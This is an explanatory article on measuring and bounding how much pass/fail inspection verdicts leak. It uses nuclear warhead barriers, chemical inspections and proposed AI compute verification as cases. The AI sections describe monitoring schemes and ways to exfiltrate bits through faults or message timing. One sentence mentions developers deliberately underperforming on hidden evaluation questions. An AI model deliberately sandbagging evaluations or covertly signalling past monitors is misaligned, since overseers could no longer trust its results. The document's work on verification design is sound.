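# How much pass/fail verification reveals: bounding and budgeting the information in inspection verdicts

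## What a pass/fail inspection releases, and to whom

In pass/fail verification, the inspecting party never sees the evidence. A machine or closed facility examines a confidential object or data, checks it against an agreed rule, and releases only a short result, usually "pass" or "fail". Nuclear laboratories have designed such schemes for decades so that a state can prove it is dismantling real warheads without revealing how they work. More recently, researchers have proposed similar schemes for agreements between states on artificial intelligence.

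Each pass/fail result reveals very little about the inspected party, which is why it might agree to be inspected. But an inspector who collects many results, and chooses each test based on the last result, can piece together facts that nobody agreed to disclose. Two branches of computer science offer ways to quantify this leakage. Quantitative information flow measures how much a system's output reveals about its secret input, and leakage-resilient cryptography designs schemes that stay secure after an attacker has learned a limited amount about the secret.

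### A secret number

Suppose one party, the host, holds a secret whole number from 1 to 1,024. Another party, the inspector, may ask yes/no questions about it, and the host answers truthfully. Each question is a check, which is a test with a fixed set of possible answers that runs on the host's confidential data, and each answer is a verdict. At the start, the inspector has no reason to favour any number, so it gives each one a probability of 1/1,024. These starting probabilities are the inspector's prior.

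The inspector first asks whether the number is above 512. Either answer rules out half of the candidates, which provides one bit of information if all candidates are equally likely. If the answer is yes, the inspector next asks whether the number is above 768, and so on. Halving 1,024 candidates ten times leaves one, so the transcript (the whole sequence of verdicts) identifies the number even though no single verdict does.

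An agreement would normally permit a much narrower check. Suppose it allows the inspector to test only whether the number is at most 900. A pass leaves 900 of the 1,024 candidates and reveals log₂(1,024/900), or about 0.19 bits. A fail leaves 124 candidates and reveals about 3 bits. The host cannot withhold the 0.19 bits, because the inspector needs to learn that the number is within the limit. But if the inspector may set a new limit each time, a series of innocent-looking limits (900, then 450, then 675) can soon identify the number, as the ten questions did.

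How much a pass reveals also depends on the inspector's prior. An inspector whose spies had already narrowed the number to between 890 and 910 would learn about 0.93 bits from the same pass, since it leaves 11 of 21 candidates. The host rarely knows this prior, and Macdonald and Kemp (2018) note in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* that a warhead's owner will usually have to guess at it.

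Real checks also make errors. A table that gives the probability of each verdict for each possible value of the secret fully describes a check; information theorists call this table a channel. For "at most 900", the table has 1,024 rows and two columns, and every entry is 0 or 1. If a meter with small, independent random errors in each reading replaced the truthful host, the rows near 900 would hold entries such as 0.7 and 0.3. An inspector who could repeat the check many times would then learn from the share of passes how close the number is to the limit.

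### Warheads behind an information barrier

A state that dismantles warheads under a treaty could cheat by taking apart dummies and hiding the real weapons, so the inspector wants proof that each object is genuine. The host fears that a rival who learned a warhead's design could tailor countermeasures to it. Macdonald and Kemp write that this concern has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) also cites proliferation as a concern.

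The traditional answer is the information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that measures the secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed, non-sensitive result. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, describes the basic design. Any useful radiation measurement of a classified object produces classified data, so the detector and the electronics that compare its reading with a public threshold sit inside the barrier. Outside the barrier, the inspector sees a green light if the reading is consistent with the host's declaration and a red light if it is not. One such system tests three attributes of a plutonium object: that plutonium is present, that the ratio of its isotopes is below one threshold, and that its mass is above another.

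Thresholds have to describe real warheads, so choosing them can reveal information. The list of attributes may therefore be sensitive before anyone has measured anything, according to the 2017 paper. Template matching avoids this by comparing each object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, perhaps one the inspector picked at random from missiles on active duty.

Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, built a template-matching barrier from about $700 worth of parts. It records a gamma-ray spectrum, a count of photons sorted by energy into 2,500 bins, and computes the largest gap between the spectrum's cumulative distribution and the template's. A gap under 0.010 counts as a match. Over 50 one-minute measurements of a valid item (a cobalt-60 source standing in for a warhead), the gap averaged 0.004 ± 0.003. With a weak caesium source beside the cobalt,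 it averaged 0.016 ± 0.003. The threshold separates these two cases well, but an item whose typical gap was close to 0.010 would pass some runs and fail others, as happens with the scattering meter for numbers near 900. The device can also hold three templates at once. It lights a lamp for the one that matches, or a fourth lamp if none does, so its verdict has four possible values.

The hard part has been designing a barrier that satisfies both sides at once. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Philippe, Barak and Glaser, distinguishes certification, which assures the host that the device cannot reveal classified information, from authentication, which assures the inspector that the device works as designed and displays genuine measurements. Whichever side supplies the equipment, the other has reason to suspect it. MacArthur's partial remedy is to run the machine in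 an open mode on unclassified material, with the data streams in full view, and to restrict the display only when a classified item is in place. Developers in the United States, a British-Norwegian project, and an initiative of Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency have all produced prototypes. Yet according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), no arms-control agreement has so far led a state to try proving to another party that it had dismantled its warheads.

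Philippe and colleagues add that a trusted barrier with a one-bit display counts as a zero-knowledge proof, meaning one that reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Their definition of a perfectly zero-knowledge proof requires any two objects that satisfy the claim to produce observations with the same probability distribution. The check "at most 900" meets that standard, because every complying number is certain to pass, but a pass still rules out 124 candidates. The inspector learns nothing beyond the claim, yet the claim itself is information. If the host proved the true answer to each of the ten questions, the inspector would learn the number even if every proof were perfectly zero-knowledge.

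Chemical inspections reveal more than the single bit of a pass/fail verdict, but they too can limit what inspectors learn in order to protect the host's secrets. According to *A data analysis routine to protect confidential information during GC-MS analysis*, the commission that prepared the way for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decided that inspectors needed instruments that record chemicals relevant to the inspection and suppress everything else. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* describes a "restricted" mode of analysis that some companies require to protect trade secrets. In that mode, analysts cannot look up a sample's components in the general reference libraries, and the laboratory acknowledges that they may be unable to characterise the sample fully.

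### Verdicts about AI workloads

Agreements on AI would create the same conflict over different secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test whether a new model could help with weapons of mass destruction before they deploy it widely. To check such a rule, someone must establish which models, data and code a state used, and these are what the state most wants to protect from theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and calls the necessary infrastructure "a tall order".

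A newer design tries to do without any digital machine that both sides must trust. It comes from *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper offered as a draft for other experts to correct. (The paper calls the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier", as much of the AI literature does.) The inspector holds only hashes of the host's data. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, a different file in practice gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes using devices called network taps to hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre.

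One challenge runs as follows.

1. A user's request enters a cluster of AI chips and the model's reply leaves it. The tap hashes the passing traffic in groups of packets, with no record of where one message ends and the next begins.
2. Both parties receive and store the hashes. The host recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else. It keeps the underlying data and writes a manifest, a list of claims about which hashes belong to which piece of work.
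3. At some later date the inspector picks a random sample of hashes and sends the challenge over a one-way link.
4. The host feeds the matching data into the evaluation environment, an isolated computing facility on the host's premises. It holds at least three separate sets of computers: one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts.
5. Each set checks that the data produce the challenged hashes, repeats the declared computation to see whether it gives the recorded output, and screens the work against the agreed rules, for instance whether the model is on the list of approved models.
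6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the environment releases the result to both parties. When nothing is wrong, the release can consist of the challenged hashes alone. When something is, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

An inspection can have more than two outcomes. The host may fail to supply data that match a hash, the repeated computation may not reproduce the recorded output, or the computers may disagree, in which case nothing is disclosed and an investigation begins. Cankaya warns that someone who caused such faults on purpose could send one bit with each. Every outcome the inspector can distinguish, including silence, belongs on the list of possible verdicts. A release that identifies the offending hash can carry more than one bit. If a challenge covered 1,024 hashes, the choice of hash alone could carry ten bits, as much as the whole secret number.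 A host that complies, and whose work the software screens correctly, would never trigger such a release.

The inspector also has more room to choose than in a warhead inspection. A barrier tests a few attributes against thresholds the parties fixed in advance, while the evaluation environment runs programs. Cankaya also wants the inspector to be able to rescreen old records with newer software. According to the working paper, the system would screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling. Most of the verdicts would be expected passes, each revealing a tiny fraction of a bit, but there would be a great many of them.

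In the paper's worst case, the inspector is a pact between a government and all of its domestic companies, which together want the host's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), code and training data. A host planning for this case has to assume that whatever reaches the inspecting state also reaches the host's commercial rivals. Cankaya thinks even a single-digit number of bits leaked from the evaluation environment could matter, and leaves open what leakage budget, if any, would be acceptable for technical failures and retries.

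### Honest equipment, curious inspector

Any bound on what verdicts reveal depends on an assumption about the threat. For pass/fail schemes, the fitting assumption is that the equipment works as specified, so each check answers the agreed question and the inspector receives only the verdict. The inspector follows the rules, but chooses permitted questions in order to learn more than whether the host complies.

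Faulty or tampered equipment is a separate problem. A device can hide information in the timing of its messages or in the modulation of a light signal. To prevent this, Cankaya would have the host convert the signal from light to electricity and back, then send it on at batched or random times. Philippe and colleagues consider a barrier, supplied by the inspector, that could secretly test for something other than what was agreed. In their protocol, the host takes custody of the device and commits to its outputs. The host can then test the device as destructively as it likes, and hands over those outputs only when satisfied that the device worked as agreed.

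A rigged device that passes those tests can still send no more information than its display can show, as long as the display is its only output. An upper bound based only on the number of possible transcripts therefore still holds. An estimate based on the channel of the agreed check does not, because the device is not running that check.

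## Naming the secret and choosing a measure of leakage

The check "at most 900" on the secret number reveals 0.19 bits when it passes and 3 bits when it fails. The average is 0.53 bits, because passes are far more common. The check also doubles the inspector's chance of guessing the number in one try, from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024, and by that measure it leaks 1 bit. If the host cares only about hiding whether the number is odd or even, the check leaks nothing, because exactly half of the passing numbers and half of the failing numbers are odd.

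All of these figures are correct. The number of bits leaked has no single value until the parties settle which secret they mean, what the inspector already believes about it, and what the inspector would gain from knowing it.

### Which secret

AI inspections would use data that contain many secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe re-running part of a training run, which requires giving the trusted data centre the whole training transcript, including the model's architecture, data and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Baker and colleagues would also have an inspector check claims about training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. In Cankaya and colleagues' network-tap scheme, a host that encrypts its internal traffic would store the session keys with its records so that the verification computers can decrypt the traffic later.

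Suppose a developer wants to protect four things:

- a yes/no fact about its training method, say whether it trained on the outputs of a competitor's model (at most 1 bit)
- its choice among 1,000 plausible training configurations (just under 10 bits)
- a 128-bit encryption key
- the full weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, which take up 1.6 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

One leaked bit can settle the yes/no fact. The same amount halves the list of possible configurations, leaves 2¹²⁷ possible keys, and is a tiny fraction of the information in the weights. But the secrets overlap, because the full training records include the yes/no fact. One leaked bit about the records may therefore be the bit the developer most wanted to keep secret. A single total for "the host's data" would hide this, so each secret needs its own figure.

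A check can also leak information about a secret it does not measure. If the inspector knows that a developer's larger models always use more computing power, a verdict about computing power is evidence about model size. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) shows how to calculate this indirect leakage when the adversary knows how the two secrets are related.

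The inspector may have secrets too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes tests that hide the model's weights and architecture from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to do well, or deliberately badly, on those questions. The result of such a test leaks information about the model to the evaluator and about the questions to the developer.

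### One small check, measured several ways

Using four training methods instead of 1,000 configurations keeps the arithmetic short. The methods differ in whether they stay within an agreed compute limit and in whether they use synthetic data (training text written by another model). The agreed check tests only the compute limit, and it makes no errors.

| Method | Within the limit? | Synthetic data? | Inspector's prior | Verdict |
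|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 1/2 | pass |
| B | yes | yes | 1/4 | pass |
| C | no | no | 1/8 | fail |
| D | no | yes | 1/8 | fail |

Shannon entropy measures the inspector's uncertainty about the secret X:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits

This number is the average number of questions an inspector would need if free to ask any yes/no question. Asking "is it A?", then "is it B?", then "is it C?" takes 1.75 questions on average. The lecture slides *Quantitative Information Leakage* describe Shannon entropy as the natural measure for an attacker who may ask whether the secret belongs to any set of values and who wants to finish in few questions. They describe this model as less natural for security in general, but it is close to the situation of an inspector with a supply of pass/fail checks.

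A pass, which has probability 3/4, leaves A at 2/3 and B at 1/3, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. A fail leaves C and D equally likely, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average of these, weighted by the probability of each verdict, is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), where Y stands for the verdict. Mutual information is the drop from the first figure to the second:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1.75 − 0.94 = 0.81 bits

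Guessing entropy counts guesses instead of questions. If the inspector guesses the candidates one by one, from most to least probable, the expected number of guesses is G(X) = Σ i × pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate guessed. This number is 1.875 before the verdict and 1.375 after it, so the verdict saves the inspector half a guess on average.

Vulnerability allows only one guess. It is the largest probability in the prior, here 1/2, because the best guess is A. After the verdict, the inspector guesses A on a pass and either C or D on a fail, and is right with probability

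V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) × maxₓ p(x|y) = 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8

Min-entropy converts vulnerability into bits: H∞(X) = log₂(1/V(X)). It falls from 1 bit to 0.68 bits, and the fall is the min-entropy leakage:

log₂(V(X|Y) / V(X)) = log₂(5/4) = 0.32 bits

The formula averages the chances of success before taking the logarithm. This order matters because averaging the logarithms instead can produce negative leakage, according to the lecture slides. In this example, the result would be −0.055 bits if the check gave the wrong verdict a quarter of the time.

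As with the secret number, a different prior changes the figures. An inspector who thought all four methods equally likely would gain exactly 1 bit by either measure. One who had already narrowed the choice to A or C, and thought them equally likely, would also gain 1 bit, but would then know the method.

These calculations also assume that the prior is accurate. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, allows the adversary to hold mistaken beliefs. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone extend min-entropy to cover side information that is inaccurate, misleading or out of date.

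### Averages and single verdicts

Mutual information and min-entropy leakage both average over the possible verdicts, so they suit parties deciding in advance whether to permit a check. A host keeping a running tally during inspections may instead want to know how much the actual verdict leaked, and the usual formulas can give misleading results for a single verdict.

Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, review a simple case. A secret has three possible values, with probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and a program reveals only whether it is the first. If it is not, the adversary has ruled out the most likely value, but the remaining two are equally likely, so the Shannon entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit. Subtracting the new entropy from the old gives a leakage of −0.33 bits, even though the adversary has learned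 something. An unexpected fail in an inspection could have the same effect.

Soares and colleagues trace the problem to the double role of the adversary's belief, which both guides the guess and serves as the standard for judging it. After a verdict, the old belief still explains what the adversary would have guessed, but the new belief is a better standard for judging that guess. In the three-value case, uncertainty measured against the new belief is 4 bits for the old belief and 1 bit for the new one. The verdict therefore revealed 3 bits. The method used for "at most 900", taking the base-2 logarithm of one over the verdict's probability, gives the same result.

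Single-run figures are also a poor guide for comparing two designs. Soares and colleagues give the example of a company that answers a yes/no health query wrongly one time in three, then adds a second step that flips half of the "yes" answers to "no". In a run where the second step flips a "yes" to "no", an adversary's calculated chance of guessing correctly falls from 2/3 to 5/9, so the step appears to help. But if the true answer was "no", the adversary who sees the final answer guesses right and the one who sees the intermediate answer guesses wrong.

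A stricter option is to judge a check by the verdict that would reveal the most. This quickly becomes useless, because any check that could identify the secret then counts as a total leak. The question "is it configuration 417?" has a one-in-a-thousand chance of identifying the configuration and otherwise rules out only one candidate, but by this standard it is as bad as publishing the configuration.

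### Smith's two programs

Mutual information was close to becoming the standard measure of leakage when Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) presented two programs that this measure ranks badly against each other. Both work on a secret of 8k binary digits, with every value equally likely.

The all-or-nothing program looks at the last three digits. If they are all 0, which happens one time in eight, it outputs the entire secret. Otherwise it outputs 1. The last-digits program always outputs only the last k + 1 digits.

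Mutual information is about k + 0.169 bits for the all-or-nothing program and k + 1 bits for the last-digits program, so the last-digits program appears slightly worse. When k = 16, the secret is as long as a common encryption key, and the measures compare as follows.

| 128-bit secret | All-or-nothing program | Last-digits program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 16.2 bits | 17 bits |
| Average guesses still needed | 1.3 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10³³ |
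| Chance of a correct first guess | 1 in 8 | about 4 in 10³⁴ |
| Min-entropy leakage | 125 bits | 17 bits |

The first two rows mislead because they are averages. The all-or-nothing program reveals 128 bits one time in eight and 0.19 bits the rest of the time, and the average of about 16 bits describes neither outcome. Guessing entropy is even more misleading. It makes the all-or-nothing program look a hundred thousand times safer, because the seven cases in eight where the adversary still has nearly everything to guess outweigh the one where nothing is left to guess. An inspection that returns a bare pass on most days and a detailed report on a bad day has a similar profile.

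A classical result, Fano's inequality, does turn Shannon entropy into a limit on guessing. For a secret with N possible values, the chance of a wrong guess is at least

(H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂(N − 1)

For both of Smith's programs this gives about 86%. That is close to the true figure of 87.5% for the all-or-nothing program, but far too low for the last-digits program, where a guess is almost certain to be wrong. Smith concludes that nobody can strengthen the inequality much, because it must also hold for programs like the all-or-nothing one. A host that knows only the mutual information therefore has to plan for a one-in-seven chance of losing the key, even though the key may be safe.

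Min-entropy leakage avoids this by definition. If the remaining min-entropy is h bits, the average chance of guessing correctly in one try, called the vulnerability, is exactly 2⁻ʰ. The measure also partly covers repeated guessing, because m guesses succeed with probability at most m times the vulnerability.

### Where min-entropy leakage falls short

Smith also points out that his proposed measure can be nearly equal for programs that pose different threats. A third program always reveals all but the last three bits of the 128-bit secret. Its min-entropy leakage is 125 bits, practically the same as for the all-or-nothing program. An adversary with eight guesses would be certain to find the secret after the third program, but would have only about a one-in-eight chance after the all-or-nothing program. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program might be more dangerous,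 since the adversary would know when it had the secret and could refrain from guessing otherwise.

Min-entropy leakage can be zero even when the inspector has learned something. Suppose the compute-limit check gives the wrong verdict a quarter of the time. Method A is then the best guess after either verdict, so the inspector's overall chance of guessing right stays at 1/2 and the min-entropy leakage is zero. But a fail lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the probabilities of C and D. Mutual information does count such changes, and here it is 0.14 bits.

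Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, give a pair of noisy channels that differ in the same way. Each has three possible secrets and three outputs, and each doubles the chance of a correct guess from 1/3 to 2/3 if the secrets are equally likely. In the first channel, the remaining 1/3 probability is split evenly between the other two secrets. In the second, it all falls on one of them, so every output rules out a secret. The largest possible mutual information is 1/3 of a bit for the first channel and 2/3 of a bit for the second. Braun and colleagues count this difference against the Shannon measure, because an attacker with one guess does equally well with either channel. If an inspector gets a second guess, the difference counts in the measure's favor, because the chance of success is then 5/6 with the first channel and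 1 with the second.

Mutual information is also easier to add up across checks. Suppose that a second check on the four training methods tests for synthetic data. On the inspector's original prior, the mutual information is 0.81 bits for the compute check and 0.95 bits for the synthetic-data check, or 1.77 bits when summed before rounding. Together the checks identify the method, which reveals slightly less, 1.75 bits. If the parties fix the checks in advance and the checks' random errors are independent, the sum never understates the total. The sum of min-entropy leakages can understate it even then. The two checks separately leak 0.32 and 0.58 bits, or 0.91 bits when summed before rounding, but together they leak 1 bit because they raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/2 to 1.

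### Gain functions

*Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* lists the long-running dispute between supporters of the two measures among the field's main open issues. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith offered a way around it in 2012. In their approach, the analyst writes down what the adversary wants instead of arguing over which kind of uncertainty matters. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) restates their definitions.

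A gain function g(w, x) gives the adversary's gain from choosing guess w when the secret is really x. In the original version gains run from 0 for a useless guess to 1 for an ideal one. The g-vulnerability is the expected gain from the best available guess:

V_g(X) = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

After a verdict, the inspector recalculates V_g(X) with the updated probabilities. Averaging the results over the verdicts gives V_g(X|Y), and the g-leakage is log₂(V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X)). If g is 1 for an exact guess and 0 for anything else, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

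Other gain functions give other answers for the error-free compute check:

- An inspector allowed two guesses gains 1 if the method is either of the two named. Naming A and B succeeds with probability 3/4 beforehand. After the verdict, two guesses always suffice.
- An inspector who profits from partial knowledge gains 1 for the right method and 1/2 for a method that matches on only one of the two features. The best guess is A throughout, except after a fail, and the expected gain rises from 11/16 to 13/16.
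- An inspector who cares only whether the host used synthetic data guesses "yes" or "no". The best guess beforehand is "no", which is right with probability 5/8. After the verdict the average is still 5/8.

| What the inspector wants | Before the verdict | After the verdict | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few yes/no questions (Shannon) | 1.75 bits | 0.94 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Few guesses (guessing entropy) | 1.875 guesses | 1.375 guesses | 0.5 guesses |
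| The exact method, one guess | 1/2 | 5/8 | 0.32 bits |
| The exact method, two guesses | 3/4 | 1 | 0.42 bits |
| A full or partial match | 11/16 | 13/16 | 0.24 bits |
| Whether the host used synthetic data | 5/8 | 5/8 | 0 bits |

The zero in the last row means only that the verdict does not improve the inspector's best guess. A pass still makes synthetic data slightly less likely and a fail makes it more likely, and the mutual information between the verdict and that property is 0.016 bits.

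Once a gain function is chosen, leakage can still be measured as a ratio or a difference. Alvim and colleagues consider a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program that reveals one user's password. For an adversary who wants the entire database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For one who wants any single password, it rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the ratio gives 10 bits of leakage in each case, even though the first adversary still has almost no chance and the second is certain to succeed. The additive version of g-leakage, V_g(X|Y) − V_g(X), distinguishes the two cases because it is negligible for the first adversary and about 0.999 for the second.

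Differences can mislead as well. Alvim and colleagues consider a rise from one in a million to 30% more important than a rise from 40% to 70%, yet both are differences of about 30 percentage points. When gains are in money, the additive version also gives the expected profit from an attack, which an adversary can weigh against the cost.

With suitable gain functions, additive g-leakage equals mutual information or guessing-entropy leakage, so a host that chooses mutual information also implicitly chooses a gain function. For guessing entropy, the adversary's "guess" is a complete ordering of the candidates, and the gain is the negative of the true candidate's position in that ordering. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) generalises the framework to cover several newer measures.

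Getting both parties to agree on the gain function is difficult. A developer that assigns a high value to the synthetic-data question tells the inspector where to look, much as a list of warhead attributes can be sensitive before anyone takes a measurement. The parties may also disagree about how much a nearly correct guess is worth, and neither has much reason to be candid. If they can't agree, one option is to use the channel's min-capacity, which is an upper bound on the ratio form of g-leakage for every gain function with non-negative gains, but overstates the harm in most cases.

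### From a list of secrets to a measure

The parties can work through the choice in this order.

1. List each secret separately, including the inspector's own and any that the inspector could infer from a related one. "The training run" is too broad an entry if one property of it is worth more than the rest.
2. Describe the harmful use of each secret: who would use it and for what, how many guesses they could afford, what a near miss would be worth to them, and whether a wrong guess would cost them anything. The host should do this privately first.
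3. Choose the measure that limits that use, and state the prior that goes with it. Where nobody can defend a particular prior, use a ceiling that holds for all of them.

For the developer's four secrets, this might give the following.

| Secret | Harmful use | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no fact about training | A rival learns whether a method is worth copying | Chance of a correct answer, before and after, as a difference |
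| One of 1,000 configurations | A rival tries out the likeliest ones | g-leakage with as many guesses as the rival can afford trial runs |
| 128-bit key | An attacker tests keys by computer until one works | Min-entropy leakage |
| Full weights | A rival runs the model or a close copy | g-leakage with a gain for near copies |

A limit in bits works badly for the yes/no fact. An inspector who is already 90% sure of the answer needs only 0.15 bits of min-entropy leakage, or 0.47 bits of mutual information, to become certain, so a limit of half a bit would permit full disclosure even though it sounds strict.

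Bits work well for the key. If 100 bits of min-entropy remain and an attacker can test 2⁶⁰ keys, the chance of finding the right one is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

The weights are the hardest secret to describe. Even an attacker with half of them would have almost no chance of guessing the other half exactly, so vulnerability to an exact guess stays near zero long after leakage has seriously harmed the host. A gain function that counts near copies would need a test of whether a copy is close enough, such as matching the original model's score on an agreed set of tasks, and a prior over possible weights, which nobody has. Until someone supplies both, the host can at least bound the leakage by counting the possible transcripts, which requires neither.

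## The most that one verdict can reveal

A host can limit what one verdict reveals by counting the check's possible answers, even if it doesn't know how valuable its secret is or what the inspector already suspects. If there are m possible answers, one verdict multiplies the inspector's average chance of guessing the secret by at most m, which is log₂ m bits of min-entropy leakage. A pass/fail verdict therefore leaks at most one bit, whether the secret is a 128-bit key or the full weights of a model.

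### A bound from counting answers

The proof compares two inspectors with the same prior.

1. The informed inspector receives the verdict. Its best strategy is a plan with one guess for each of the m answers.
2. The blind inspector receives nothing. It borrows the plan, picks one of the m answers at random and makes the guess that goes with it.
3. One time in m, the blind inspector happens to pick the answer that the check would have given, and so makes the same guess as the informed one. It is therefore right at least 1/m as often.
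4. The best blind guess does at least as well as this lottery. The chance of success without the verdict, V(X), is therefore at least V(X|Y)/m.

So V(X|Y)/V(X) is at most m, and the min-entropy leakage is at most log₂ m. These bounds hold regardless of the prior, the size of the secret or how the check works. They hold even if the check makes random errors or rigged equipment tests for the wrong thing, as long as the inspector still sees one of m answers.

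### Min-capacity

Many checks leak less than log₂ m on every prior, and the channel shows how much less. The largest min-entropy leakage over all priors is the min-capacity:

min-capacity = log₂ Σ_y maxₓ p(y|x)

To calculate it, take the largest entry in each column of the table (one column per verdict), add these up, and take the logarithm. École Polytechnique's *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014), a set of lecture slides, derives the formula from one inequality:

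V(X|Y) = Σ_y maxₓ p(x) p(y|x) ≤ maxₓ p(x) × Σ_y maxₓ p(y|x)

The first factor on the right is V(X), so the verdict can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most the sum of the column maxima. The two sides are equal when all secrets are equally likely. No entry in the table exceeds 1, so the maxima of m columns add up to at most m, which gives log₂ m again.

For "at most 900", both columns contain a 1, so the sum is 2 and the min-capacity is 1 bit. If the meter were noisy and the highest probability of each verdict were 0.95, the sum would be 1.9 and the min-capacity 0.93 bits. The formula in *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (2020) includes only the rows with a non-zero prior probability. An inspector who already knew that the number was below 900 would learn nothing from the error-free check, and the formula gives zero because every remaining row has a 1 under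 "pass".

The slides add that min-capacity is zero only if all rows are the same, that is, when the verdict does not depend on the secret. Any useful check therefore has nonzero min-capacity, even if it leaks nothing under a particular prior. The compute-limit check that errs a quarter of the time did not improve the inspector's best guess about the training method, but its min-capacity is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. Shannon capacity, the largest mutual information over all priors, never exceeds min-capacity, and the two are equal for checks that make no errors. One pass/fail verdict therefore cannot carry more than one bit of mutual information either.

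### Beliefs and aims the host does not know

Min-capacity allows for any prior, but its definition still assumes an inspector who wants the exact secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, removed that assumption with a result now known as the Miracle Theorem. They proved that min-capacity is an upper bound on g-leakage for every prior and every gain function with values between 0 and 1. In 2014 Alvim and colleagues restated it for non-negative gains in general:

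log₂(V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X)) ≤ log₂ Σ_y maxₓ p(y|x)

Comparing the two inspectors also explains this result. Let S be the sum of the column maxima, and let the blind inspector pick each answer with a probability equal to its column maximum divided by S. For any secret, the blind inspector then picks each answer with at least 1/S times the probability that the check would return it. Both inspectors follow the same plan, so the blind inspector's expected gain is at least 1/S of the informed inspector's.

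This last step fails if gains can be negative, because the blind inspector's extra guesses might lose more than they gain. Suppose an inspector gains 1 for a correct accusation, loses 1 for a false one, and may say nothing. At even odds, its best expected gain is 0 before the verdict and at least 1/2 after an error-free one, so the ratio is infinite. The host can fix this by adding 1 to every gain. The best expected gain then starts at 1 and at most doubles, and the verdict still raises it by the same amount.

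To use the theorem, the host needs only the table or, failing that, the number of possible answers. It does not need to know whether spies have already narrowed down the secret, or whether the inspector wants an exact copy or a near one. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) arrived at the same quantity, which they call maximal leakage, by asking how much an observation could improve a guess about any property of the secret. Their bound holds even if the adversary decides what to guess only after seeing the output.

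Alvim and colleagues show that a check's capacity also limits what it can leak about related secrets that it never touches, whatever correlations anyone discovers later. Their example is medical research, which keeps finding links between diet and disease, so someone's favourite dish may be harmless information today and sensitive in the future.

One verdict can reach the ceiling even when the inspector is almost sure of the answer, depending on what the inspector values. Alvim and colleagues consider a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it. If one person in 125 has cancer, "no cancer" is the best guess after either result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But if correctly identifying a cancer patient is worth 124 times as much as correctly identifying a healthy person, the test multiplies the expected gain by 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83. That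 is a leakage of log₂ 1.83 = 0.87 bits, the full min-capacity. An inspector who is almost sure that the host complies, but cares mostly about the rare violation, is in much the same position. For any prior that rules nothing out, some gain function reaches the ceiling.

The theorem limits the factor by which one verdict can raise the inspector's chance of guessing a secret, but the resulting chance also depends on the inspector's prior. If the inspector has a 1/2 chance of guessing a yes/no fact, doubling that chance makes the guess certain, so one verdict can fully reveal a one-bit secret without exceeding the one-bit limit. For small secrets, the host therefore still has to estimate the prior or assume the worst.

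### Two checks with the same ceiling

Suppose the secret is a number from 0 to 1,023, written as ten binary digits, and every value is equally likely. One check tests whether the first digit is 1. Another tests whether the number is 517.

| | "Is the first digit 1?" | "Is it 517?" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct guess, before | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 |
| Chance of a correct guess, after | 2/1,024 | 2/1,024 |
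| Min-entropy leakage | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.011 bits |
| Probability of "yes" | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |
| Revealed by "yes" | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| Revealed by "no" | 1 bit | 0.0014 bits |

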